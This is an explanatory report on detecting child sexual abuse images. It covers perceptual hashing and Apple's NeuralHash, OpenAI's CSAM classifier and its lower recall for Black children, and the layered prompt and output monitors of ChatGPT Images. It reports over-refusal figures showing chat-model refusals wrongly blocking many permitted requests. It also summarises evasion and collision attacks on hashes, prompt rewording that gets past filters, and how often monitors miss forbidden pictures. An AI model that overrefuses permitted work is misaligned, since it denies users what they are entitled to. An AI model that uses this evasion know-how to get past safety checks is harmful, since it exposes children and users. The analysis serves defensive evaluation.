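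A match is also easier to explain than a classifier's score. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial service that uses both methods. If a picture matches, the service returns the distance and the name of the list that contained the hash. If not, it sends the picture to a classifier, which returns confidence scores for CSAM, other pornography and everything else. A reviewer can't tell from a CSAM score of 0.8 what in the picture led to it, whereas a match refers to a particular picture that trained analysts have already judged. The company usually can't compare the two pictures itself, however, because it doesn't have the original.

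People need to check the results of both methods before anyone reports a user to the police. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends human review before reporting. Amazon already had people verify matches in its photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025.

A reviewer checking a close match mainly has to confirm that the match is not accidental, whereas a reviewer checking a classifier's alert may be the first person to judge the picture. Matching also spares people from seeing the same abuse repeatedly. NCMEC uses it to recognise files that its analysts have already labelled, so that they can spend their time on new pictures, which may show a child who is still in danger.

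## Apple's NeuralHash and the record of hash evasion

Companies usually run hash matching on their own servers. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to do part of the work on customers' phones, with a new hash called NeuralHash. Within about two weeks, outsiders had extracted the hash from Apple's software and made two clearly different images match. Apple never launched the plan. Researchers have since tested how easily people can fool perceptual hashes, and their results conflict.

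### Apple's plan

Apple wanted to find known abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, without learning anything about customers' other pictures. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review describe the steps:

1. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its NeuralHash and compares it with an encrypted list of hashes. The encryption prevents the phone from learning whether the photo matched.
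2. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains the result and a reduced version of the picture.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account has about 30 matches.
4. A second, independent hash checks the reduced pictures on Apple's servers.
5. Apple's staff look at the pictures that still match. If they confirm abuse, they disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

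The third step relies on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into many shares. If the threshold is ten, any ten shares are enough to recover the key, but nine reveal nothing about it. Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two different governments, to make it harder for a government to add other pictures to the list.

Engineers wrote PDQ's steps by hand, whereas NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It then uses a fixed table of numbers to convert the embedding into 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a dividing line the embedding lies on. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and one bit is 1 when the first is larger. A photograph at (3, 1) and a compressed copy at (2.9, 1.2) both get a 1, while a different picture at (1, 4) gets a 0.

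Apple (2021) matched 100 million harmless photographs against hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. If false matches are independent, a library of N photos has λ = N / 1,000,000 of them on average, and the chance of at least 30 is about

P(30 or more) = Σ_{k ≥ 30} e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

For a library of five million photos, the expected number of false matches (λ) is 5, and the chance of wrongly flagging the account is about 3 in 100 trillion, well below Apple's target of one in a trillion. The assumption that false matches are independent is a weak point here too, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical photographs could get 40 false matches at once.

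### The extraction, Apple's reply and the withdrawal

MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer called Asuhariet Yvgar found NeuralHash in an existing version of the iPhone's operating system and rebuilt it. Another user then produced two different images with the same hash. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the only surprising part was that Apple's devices already contained a version of the code.

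Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. It also pointed to the later checks, including the second hash, which it kept private on its servers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought forgers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. They would need hashes from NCMEC's list and more than 30 forged images, and the reviewers would still see that the pictures were harmless.

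Green and Weaver could both be right, since Green's point is about the hash and Weaver's is about the whole system. The second hash and the reviewers were a good safeguard against false matches, but they could not catch missed ones because they would have received only photos that NeuralHash had already matched.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) quotes a letter in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that Apple had concluded it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. He wrote that scanning could give data thieves new openings, and that a tool for finding one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others. These objections would mostly apply to a perfect hash too, so the withdrawal is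 weak evidence about how well NeuralHash worked.

### Evasion, collision and inversion

Perceptual hashes can fail in three ways, which harm different people.

| Failure | What happens | Who it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An altered copy of a listed image no longer matches | The people in the image, which keeps circulating |
| Collision | A harmless image matches a listed one | The person who has the harmless image, and the reviewers who must check it |
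| Inversion | Someone learns from a hash what the image shows | The people in listed images, and users whose photos' hashes leak |

Someone could also use collisions to silence people. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who makes harmless but politically charged pictures match a list of banned images, so that a messaging service flags the people who share them.

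The evidence is mixed on inversion, which means recovering information about an image from its hash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) found that NeuralHash values reveal something about the pictures on a user's device. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024) reported reconstructing images from their hashes. A later version of that paper, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist inversion well. Until someone settles this, organizations that maintain hash lists have good reason to treat the hashes as sensitive.

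### What the main evaluations found

Struppek and colleagues ran the first broad evaluation of NeuralHash. They found that slight changes to a picture could prevent a match or force one, and concluded that hashes based on neural networks were not ready for scanning on users' devices.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye, 2022) tested whether images could be altered to evade several perceptual hashes. Its black-box attack, which did not use the hash's internal workings, succeeded for more than 99.9% of images while preserving their content. The successful changes varied so much that simple countermeasures would probably fail.

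Loosening the threshold can make evasion harder, but Jain and colleagues estimate that thresholds loose enough to help would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran a related test on a neural-network hash in *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*. They estimated almost 45 million false alarms a day at the strictest threshold they attacked. The two loosest would wrongly flag one image in ten (450 million a day) and one in five (900 million a day).

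Even the lowest of these numbers is unworkable. At ten seconds per picture, reviewing 45 million pictures would take 125,000 hours of work every day. The provider of an encrypted messaging service might also have to decrypt all those private pictures.

Prokos and colleagues tested two image-hashing systems, PhotoDNA and PDQ. They could efficiently alter a picture to match a chosen hash, and they also produced pictures that avoided detection. They judged existing hashes probably too weak for encrypted services, where a match would expose a private picture.

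Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about evasion. They found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are all considerably robust against it.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is access to the hash. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural-network hashes with the same limits on how much a picture could change. Attempts to evade NeuralHash succeeded 100% of the time when the tester had full knowledge of the hash and 35.2% of the time without it. The averages for all eight hashes were 98.6% and 20.6%. Apple planned to put NeuralHash on every phone, so the higher rate applies to that design. The lower rate is closer to what a service could expect if it kept its hash secret on a server.

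Differences in access can't fully explain the results, because Jain and colleagues' 99.9% also came from a black-box test. In the earlier version of their paper, Madden and colleagues found black-box evasion difficult under realistic limits on the number of tries and on how much the picture could change. They attribute this partly to hashes varying somewhat randomly when a picture changes, which probably makes it harder to tell whether a try came closer to success.

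Evasion succeeds more often when larger changes to the image are allowed. In tests by Sun and colleagues, testers with full knowledge evaded protected versions of the eight hashes 0.09% of the time under the strictest limit on changes, 4.6% under a middle one and 30.8% under the loosest, which left the pictures visibly worse. Hashes will therefore appear more robust in a study that counts only nearly perfect copies, but someone who trades abuse images may well accept a damaged copy.

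The success rate also depends on the threshold, so it is hard to interpret unless the study reports how many unrelated pictures match at the same threshold.

Together, the studies are strong evidence against relying on these hashes when users can examine them on their own devices. They are weaker evidence against using a secret hash on a server that limits how often people can try to evade it.

### False matches and misses without any tampering

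Perceptual hashes also produce errors when nobody is attacking them. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes a test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The test counted pairs of clearly different pictures whose hashes matched, and estimated how many of at least 4,629 duplicates or very similar pictures the hash had missed.

| Hash and threshold | False matches | Similar pictures missed |
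|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

If NeuralHash's 96 bits were random, the first false match should take about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 281 trillion. With photographs of faces, it took about 70,000. In an equally large set of photographs without people, neither NeuralHash nor the other hash tested produced any false matches. Faces have much in common, so their bits were far from random. For 30 of the 96 bits, more than 65% of the face photographs had the same value. Heavy blurring made the faces even more alike and raised the number of false matches from 12 to 270.

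The 12 false matches came from about 20.5 billion pairs. If a phone compared a portrait with a list of a million similar portraits, the chance of a false match would be about 0.06%, nearly 600 times the rate Apple had assumed. A library of 10,000 portraits would then have about six false matches on average, and if they were independent, the chance of reaching Apple's threshold of 30 would be about one in a trillion. With 50,000 portraits, it would be close to one half. The threshold would therefore have protected most people, though not everyone, even if the hash were much weaker than Apple had measured.

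Real photo libraries are more varied than a collection of mostly frontal celebrity portraits, so they would probably produce fewer false matches. The share of missed pictures is also hard to apply to abuse images, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted photographs with very similar poses as pictures that should match. A system for finding copies doesn't need to match separate photographs. They also required identical NeuralHash values, although Apple's documents indicate that close ones could count. Including similar poses may be why their PhotoDNA results look so much worse than Steinebach's, which came from compressed and resized copies.

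Apple confirmed the false matches by reproducing all the NeuralHash results, and said it was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. A version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 has similar false positive rates.

### Training a hash to resist tampering

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new hash. Its training limits how far a small change to a picture can move the hash, keeps the hashes of different pictures apart, and preserves the ability to recognise ordinary copies. The team can then prove that no change below a certain size causes evasion or a collision. The paper reports that the hash also performs well at detecting illicit content.

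Sun and colleagues got worse results with two versions of CertPHash. One version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs and the other matched 100%, which makes the second useless as a detector at that setting. A different threshold might explain the contrast with Yang and colleagues' results. Testers with full knowledge also evaded both versions about 94% of the time, using changes much larger than the guarantee covers.

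Because services can't easily switch to a new hash, Sun and colleagues developed DualShield, a two-part method that strengthens an existing hash without retraining it.

The first is randomized smoothing. The service adds random noise to both the listed picture and the uploaded one, compares their hashes, and repeats this many times. The majority decides whether they match. If the pair matches with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change to the upload smaller than

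R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the decision. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R measures the total change as a straight-line distance between the two pictures' pixel values. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. The average guarantee was about 0.3, which is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value by 0.3 would use it all up.

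The second part, hardening, slightly alters a picture before publication so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold. The table shows the average evasion success rate across the eight hashes.

| Protection | Tester with full knowledge | Black-box tester |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

These averages include the version of CertPHash that matched everything. Without it, the 11.8% would be 13.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that version.

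The protection made NeuralHash worse at recognizing copies altered by ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation. Its miss rate rose from zero to 7.7%, and another hash's rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Hardening also left visible changes in texture for some hashes, and smoothing requires many comparisons instead of one.

DualShield is also poorly suited to existing lists of abuse images. Nobody can harden a picture that is already circulating, so only the smoothing results apply, and smoothing barely helped against black-box testers. Companies that hold only hashes also could not add noise to the listed pictures. The full method could be more useful to image generator providers, who could harden every picture before delivering it. If a forbidden picture got past the output classifier and someone later added it to a list, altered copies would be easier to recognise.

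### How hash evasion compares with rewording a prompt

Hash checks miss altered photographs and prompt filters miss reworded requests for the same reason, which is that the safeguard measures similarity differently from the person viewing the photograph or the generator processing the prompt. A person can still recognise the altered photograph, and the generator still draws what the reworded prompt describes.

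Someone who wants to upload a listed photograph has to start from that photograph and keep it recognisable. Tests by Sun and colleagues show that a limit on visible damage can make evasion much harder. Prompts have no equivalent limit, because the user can discard the wording once the generator has produced the picture. A user who rewords a request for a banana can choose from an enormous number of descriptions, and any picture of a banana may do.

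Where matching happens also affects how much a user can learn from a failed attempt. Apple's design would have hidden the match result from the phone, but anyone could study the hash without Apple noticing. When a service matches uploads on its own server with a secret hash, a user has little to test against except the service's response. PDQ gives less of this protection because its code is public.

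Failed attempts also carry different risks. A blocked prompt often leads only to a refusal, after which the user can try another wording, but a failed attempt to disguise a known abuse image produces a match that can lead to a report to NCMEC.

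## OpenAI's classifier for abuse images not seen before

Hash matching can't detect abuse images that nobody has listed, such as the first photographs of a child who is being abused now, or newly generated pictures. A service needs a classifier to find these. General image classifiers only partly solve the problem, because many of them detect nudity or sex without accounting for age.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for suspected CSAM with a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and known weaknesses. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST develops open-source safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release.

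### Two ways to detect new abuse images

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches to detecting new abuse images. A developer can train a classifier directly on abuse images that an organisation such as NCMEC has verified. This requires special access, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. The other approach combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flags a picture when the first detects nudity and the second estimates that the person is a minor.

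Suppose the law prohibited the banana service from keeping any pictures of bananas. It could combine a detector for yellow objects with one for curved fruit, but the pair would miss a sliced banana and flag a yellow chilli. In the same way, the combined method can miss abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit, and it would probably also flag innocent family photographs, such as a toddler in the bath. Requiring both detectors to respond also increases the number of missed images. If each detector catches 90% of the abuse images and their errors are independent, only 81% of the images trigger both.

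Training on real abuse images avoids some of these problems, but customers often couldn't find out which approach a product used.

### Why vendors published no performance figures

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images. Most of those that platforms say they use are Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. Vendors had little commercial reason to publish results because there were few sellers and buyers, and switching costs were high.

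Companies also had reasons not to publish figures. Outsiders can't lawfully assemble a test set, and labelling one takes experts. Without a shared test, the first company to publish imperfect figures has no competitor's figures to compare them with. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that companies fear criticism and legal liability.

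This lack of information made the tools harder to use. According to François and colleagues, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, assigned reviewers to the wrong work, and sometimes gave up on a tool because they couldn't evaluate it.

Some people worry that publishing weaknesses helps offenders. François and colleagues reply that determined offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a service should have several defences so that one failure isn't enough for an offender to succeed. Their argument is fairly convincing for summary figures, since nobody can work out from a recall rate how to alter a picture. It would be less convincing for unrestricted access to the classifier, because offenders could test pictures against it. The studies of perceptual hashes found that some hashes were much easier to evade when the tester knew exactly how they worked.

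### The release and the two signals

OpenAI's classifier is free, but an organisation must apply for access and be able to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. ROOST added the classifier to Coop, its free review software, so that small companies could meet these conditions without building their own system. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the release as part of a wider effort that includes guidance for developers and support for police investigators.

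NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, and let it use data from past cases under controlled access. The classifier's main signal is a score for how likely an image is to be CSAM. A second signal indicates whether the suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes this second signal as a first for a broadly available classifier.

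The second signal could help reviewers decide what to examine first and could improve the labels on reports. Companies have labelled only a small fraction of the AI-generated files that NCMEC's staff later identified. The need is probably growing, since the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. ROOST cautions that hotline figures reflect how much people detect and report, so they can rise even when the amount of abuse material doesn't.

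A reviewer should allow for the possibility that an AI-generated image involves a real child. Safer's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains that some of this material shows entirely synthetic people, while some alters harmless photographs of real children. A service that always reviewed AI-generated images last could overlook a child whose classmates or relatives are making such pictures of them.

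### What the evaluation measured

The model card from OpenAI (2026) covers an offline evaluation, an online evaluation and tests by partners. The offline evaluation used labelled images that OpenAI had kept out of training. The card reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. The classifier performed worse for the youngest children and for some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested it on video.

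Testers can calculate recall on a labelled set because they know how many abusive images it contains. On live traffic, reviewers normally see only the images a tool flags, so they can calculate precision but don't know how many abusive images the tool missed. A company can still compare two tools by counting the confirmed abuse images each one finds.

OpenAI made such a comparison on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also estimated that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the existing tool flags 100 images, the new one flags 52, and with the same number of abusive images in both groups, precision rises by a factor of 100 / 52, or 1.92.

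The practical benefit depends on how precise the old tool was. The examples below are invented.

| Abusive images among 100 old flags | Precision of the old tool | Precision of the new tool | Drop in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | From 99 to 51 |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | From 90 to 42 |
| 40 | 40% | 77% | From 60 to 12 |

The 52 remaining flags must contain about as many abusive images as the original 100, so the old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%. The comparison doesn't show the recall of either tool. Both could have found nearly all the abuse in the uploads or missed half of it.

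OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in September 2025. If Thorn's was still the existing tool in this comparison, the result suggests an improvement over a leading product, though only on OpenAI's own traffic and at the thresholds OpenAI chose.

According to Newsroom America, three early partners reported different kinds of results. At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video tools, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

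The 72% approximates precision, but some of the other 28% could have been abuse images that were already known. It covers only high-confidence flags, and precision is probably lower for the rest. The ban rate depends partly on invideo AI's rules, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. SafetyKit's 90% is recall for one type of image, and a classifier that flagged every drawing would score 100% on it.

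### Lower recall for images of Black children

The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as those of the other groups.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test contained very few images tagged as Black. Even with 100, the 95% range around 61.3% would be about 52% to 71%, well below the next-lowest group. Other differences could explain part of the gap. For example, the images tagged as Black may have included more very young children, an age group the classifier handles less well. The training data may also have contained too few images of Black children.

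A service can't easily correct the gap by changing the threshold. Lowering it for everyone would catch more images of Black children but would also produce more false alarms in every group. Lowering it for only one group would require another model to guess each child's race, and that model would also make errors.

The gap can also weaken hash matching. If the classifier misses a new image, reviewers may never see it or add its hash to a list, which would make later copies harder to find.

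Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the disparity and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. They think other companies' classifiers probably have similar gaps, since researchers have found demographic differences in text moderation and image filtering for years. Nobody outside those companies can check, because they haven't published comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that a classifier trained on British police data would probably perform differently.

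These researchers work outside OpenAI but are not entirely independent of the release, because one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST. Their criticism of the gap is still specific and is based on OpenAI's own figures.

### Ten abusive images in a million

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 10 are abusive. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, not OpenAI's results. The classifier catches 9 of the 10 abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Precision is

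9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to look at about 112 flagged images to find each abusive one. At ten seconds per image, the whole queue would take 2.8 hours. If a better classifier found the same 9 abusive images with 48% fewer flags, the queue would shrink to about 525 images and take about 1.5 hours. More than 98% of the flags would still be false alarms.

As with the banana classifier, precision is much higher when forbidden images are more common:

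| Abusive images per million | Abusive images caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card explains this difference between test sets and live traffic. With the recall and false positive rate in this example, precision would reach fal's 72% only if about one image in 350 were abusive. If abuse was rarer than that at fal, fal's high-confidence threshold must have kept the false positive rate well below 0.1%.

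A company could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. If this cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 70%, the queue would contain 7 abusive images and about 100 false alarms, but the classifier would miss 3 abusive images instead of 1. The better threshold depends on how many reviewers the company has and what it does with flagged images.

Companies need human review because a flag can have serious consequences. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to ban users who tried to generate or upload CSAM and report them to NCMEC. Without review, the service in the first example would accuse about 1,000 innocent people for every 9 offenders, if each image came from a different user. NCMEC would also have to sort through the false reports, as it did with Amazon's.

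Human review can correct a classifier's false alarms, but it seldom catches what the classifier misses. In 2025, OpenAI described a process in which experts looked at content only after a classifier had flagged it. Even perfect reviewers could not reduce the gap in recall between racial groups in that process, because they would never see the images the classifier had not flagged.

### Uploads, generated pictures and deliberate evasion

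AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded to ChatGPT, and that other services may get different results. A service for editing family photographs receives many innocent pictures of children, while an image generator's outputs may include drawings and unusual styles. The classifier's false positive rate could differ on either service, even if abuse were equally common on both.

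The figures are also weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on images from a generator whose users are trying to mislead it. Rewritten prompts greatly raised the miss rates of the image classifiers that Xie and colleagues tested, and could do the same here. But OpenAI's classifier could be more robust, since OpenAI trained it for a narrower task.

Testing this directly is difficult because, according to OpenAI, US law prohibits adversarial testing of AI models with real or simulated CSAM. François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive only the results, broken down by type of image and demographic group. This would allow fair comparisons between vendors. To measure resistance to evasion, the organisation would also need legal permission to include images altered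 or generated to mislead a classifier.

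## The layered safeguards of ChatGPT Images, 2025 to 2026

In ChatGPT, the classifier for abuse images is one of several checks between a user's request and a finished picture. OpenAI describes the others in system cards, which report a new model's risks, safeguards and test results. Some of these cards give separate results for the checks, so readers can work out how much each one adds.

### The path of a request

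Suppose ChatGPT banned pictures of bananas. A user uploads a photograph of a fruit bowl and asks ChatGPT to replace the apple with the fruit on the poster behind it, which happens to be a banana. In the system that OpenAI described for Images 2.5 in September 2026, the request goes through these steps:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses and the image generator never receives the request.
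2. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and pictures that the generator is about to use. The system also analyses the prompt and the uploaded picture together.
3. The generator draws the picture.
4. The monitor checks the result, and the user sees it only if it passes.

Analyzing the image and text together matters most for edits. The photograph of the fruit bowl is permitted and the sentence never mentions a banana, so a system that checked them separately could pass both.

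By March 2025, OpenAI was also matching uploads against known abuse images and setting stricter limits for users it believed to be under 18. Delivered pictures now carry metadata and an invisible watermark that identify them as AI-generated. These marks can't stop a forbidden picture from being made, but they can help people recognise it later.

Some harmful pictures would pass every check. OpenAI acknowledged that people may bully someone with pictures whose meaning only the victim understands. If classmates have turned "banana" into an insult for one pupil, a drawing of a banana can be abusive even though nothing in the request or the picture shows it. OpenAI relies on people to report such cases.

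### How the monitor differs from a fixed classifier

When the rules change, a provider has to retrain a fixed classifier, but can give a vision-language model the new rules in writing. OpenAI's monitor also processes both text and pictures. It is a reasoning model, which works through a question in steps before answering, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the content policies and the intent behind a prompt.

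A reasoning model suits rules that depend on context. Under the 2025 policies, users could generate a hateful symbol in a critical, educational or neutral setting, but not in a picture that clearly endorsed extremism. A detector that only finds the symbol can't apply this rule, but a reasoning model can also use the caption, the surroundings and the user's request.

A reasoning model can also judge the information in a picture. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous substances. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a few were accurate enough to be potentially useful. A detector for weapons or nudity would miss such pictures because the danger is in their text and diagrams. OpenAI adapted its biological safety policy for images and had the monitor apply it to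 every input and output. It then tested the monitor on 772 such images and described the recall and precision as comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gave no figures.

A written policy doesn't guarantee correct decisions. Tests by Song and colleagues showed that many models give the same answer even when the policy changes, and OpenAI still retrains its monitor as well as revising the policies. Because the same monitor checks both inputs and outputs, if it misapplies a rule to the prompt, it may make the same mistake with the picture.

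### What refusals cost in March 2025

The GPT-4o image system, which OpenAI released in March 2025, had a slightly different first layer, in which the chat model itself could refuse to start the image generator. OpenAI tested the system with and without these refusals, so the results show what the refusals prevented and how many permitted requests they blocked.

Outside testers tried to get forbidden pictures by any method they liked, and OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test with two scores. The first measures how often the system avoids producing a forbidden picture, and the second measures how often it allows a permitted request. With only prompt and output blocking, the system scored 0.955 on the first and 0.941 on the second. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first score to 0.971 but lowered the second to 0.856.

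Refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but increased wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If each rate came from 1,000 requests, the extra layer would have prevented 16 unsafe results and refused 85 more permitted requests, or about five for every unsafe result prevented.

The balance varied a lot between test sets. The table shows the scores as percentage error rates, first without and then with chat-model refusals.

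| Test set | Unsafe results | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all topics | 4.5 → 2.9 | 5.9 → 14.4 |
| Outside testers, erotic | 2.9 → 2.1 | 8.8 → 11.6 |
| Outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 20.5 |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1 → 2.5 | 10.1 → 17.0 |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 7.1 → 6.8 | 0.4 → 0.7 |

Refusals had both their largest benefit and their largest downside with violent, abusive and hateful pictures. One likely reason is that the policy generally allowed violence in art and fiction but restricted photorealistic gore. The chat model had to predict how graphic a battle scene would be before the picture existed, while the output monitor could check the finished picture.

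On prompts meant to reflect real use, refusals changed both rates by only 0.3 points. The outside testers probably wrote many permitted requests that closely resembled forbidden ones, which most users seldom do. Even a small change can affect many people, since OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion pictures a week. If all of these came from permitted requests and the 2025 rates still applied, a 0.3-point increase would mean about 12 million more wrongful refusals a week.

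The system produced unsafe results more often on the realistic prompts than on the hostile ones. OpenAI had chosen the prompts from its safety categories, so this doesn't mean that 7% of ordinary pictures were unsafe. The realistic prompts may have included more borderline requests, on which the safeguards and the automatic judge disagreed.

### Do the layers miss the same pictures?

Suppose the banana service has a prompt check and a picture check, and each misses 10% of forbidden requests. The share that gets past both is

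P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the errors are independent, the second factor is still 10%, and the two checks together miss 1%. If the second check fails on exactly the same requests as the first, the factor is 100%, and the two together miss 10%, the same as the first check alone.

Using two checks can also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests, together they block 1.99% when their errors are independent and 1% when their errors coincide. The checks that work best together against forbidden pictures can therefore also cause the most false alarms.

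The system card for Images 2.0 has the numbers needed to test whether the prompt check and the picture check are independent. OpenAI let the model draw pictures from hostile prompts, then had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. For each picture judged forbidden, OpenAI recorded whether each check would have caught it. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

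| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by the picture check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The two checks made nearly independent errors. In standard mode, the picture check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught all but 27 of those. Independent errors would have left about 20, a difference barely larger than chance would explain. Adding the prompt check cut the share of missed pictures by more than two thirds, which is good evidence for using both checks, even though the prompt check was clearly the weaker of the two.

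Forbidden pictures got past the checks in 0.84% of all attempts in thinking mode, almost the same as the 0.87% in standard mode. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a hostile request into a safe picture, and it drew forbidden pictures less than a third as often as standard mode did. But the checks missed more than three times as large a share of the forbidden pictures it drew.

If the two checks had worked as well as they did in standard mode, the rate would have been 6.7% × 3.9%, or about 0.26%. The model itself and the checks apparently stopped many of the same requests. Both the model and a filter can easily handle an obviously hostile request, the model by softening it and the filter by blocking it, so the forbidden pictures that remain tend to come from less obvious requests. OpenAI also ran the same prompts several times to get 6,944 pictures, so a few difficult prompts may account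 for many of the misses.

These figures come from prompts that OpenAI wrote in advance. When someone deliberately looks for gaps, the checks' errors may be less independent. Xie and colleagues found that image classifiers can misjudge pictures made from rewritten prompts more often, so a wording that gets past the first check could also make the second more likely to fail.

### The September 2026 test

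OpenAI reported how the complete Images 2.5 system handled hostile prompts. It tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The rate of unsafe pictures reaching the user was 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

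The table gives Sunburst's results for some of the categories, in percent. The last column shows how often Images 2.0 let an unsafe picture through.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
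| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |

Sexual and political prompts produced similarly few unsafe pictures, but for different reasons. The system blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts. Most political prompts produced a picture that broke no rule, perhaps because the model softened the request or failed to detect the prompt's implied meaning. If the checks stopped working, up to 89.6% of the sexual prompts and 9.6% of the political ones could produce an unsafe picture. The true shares could be lower, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

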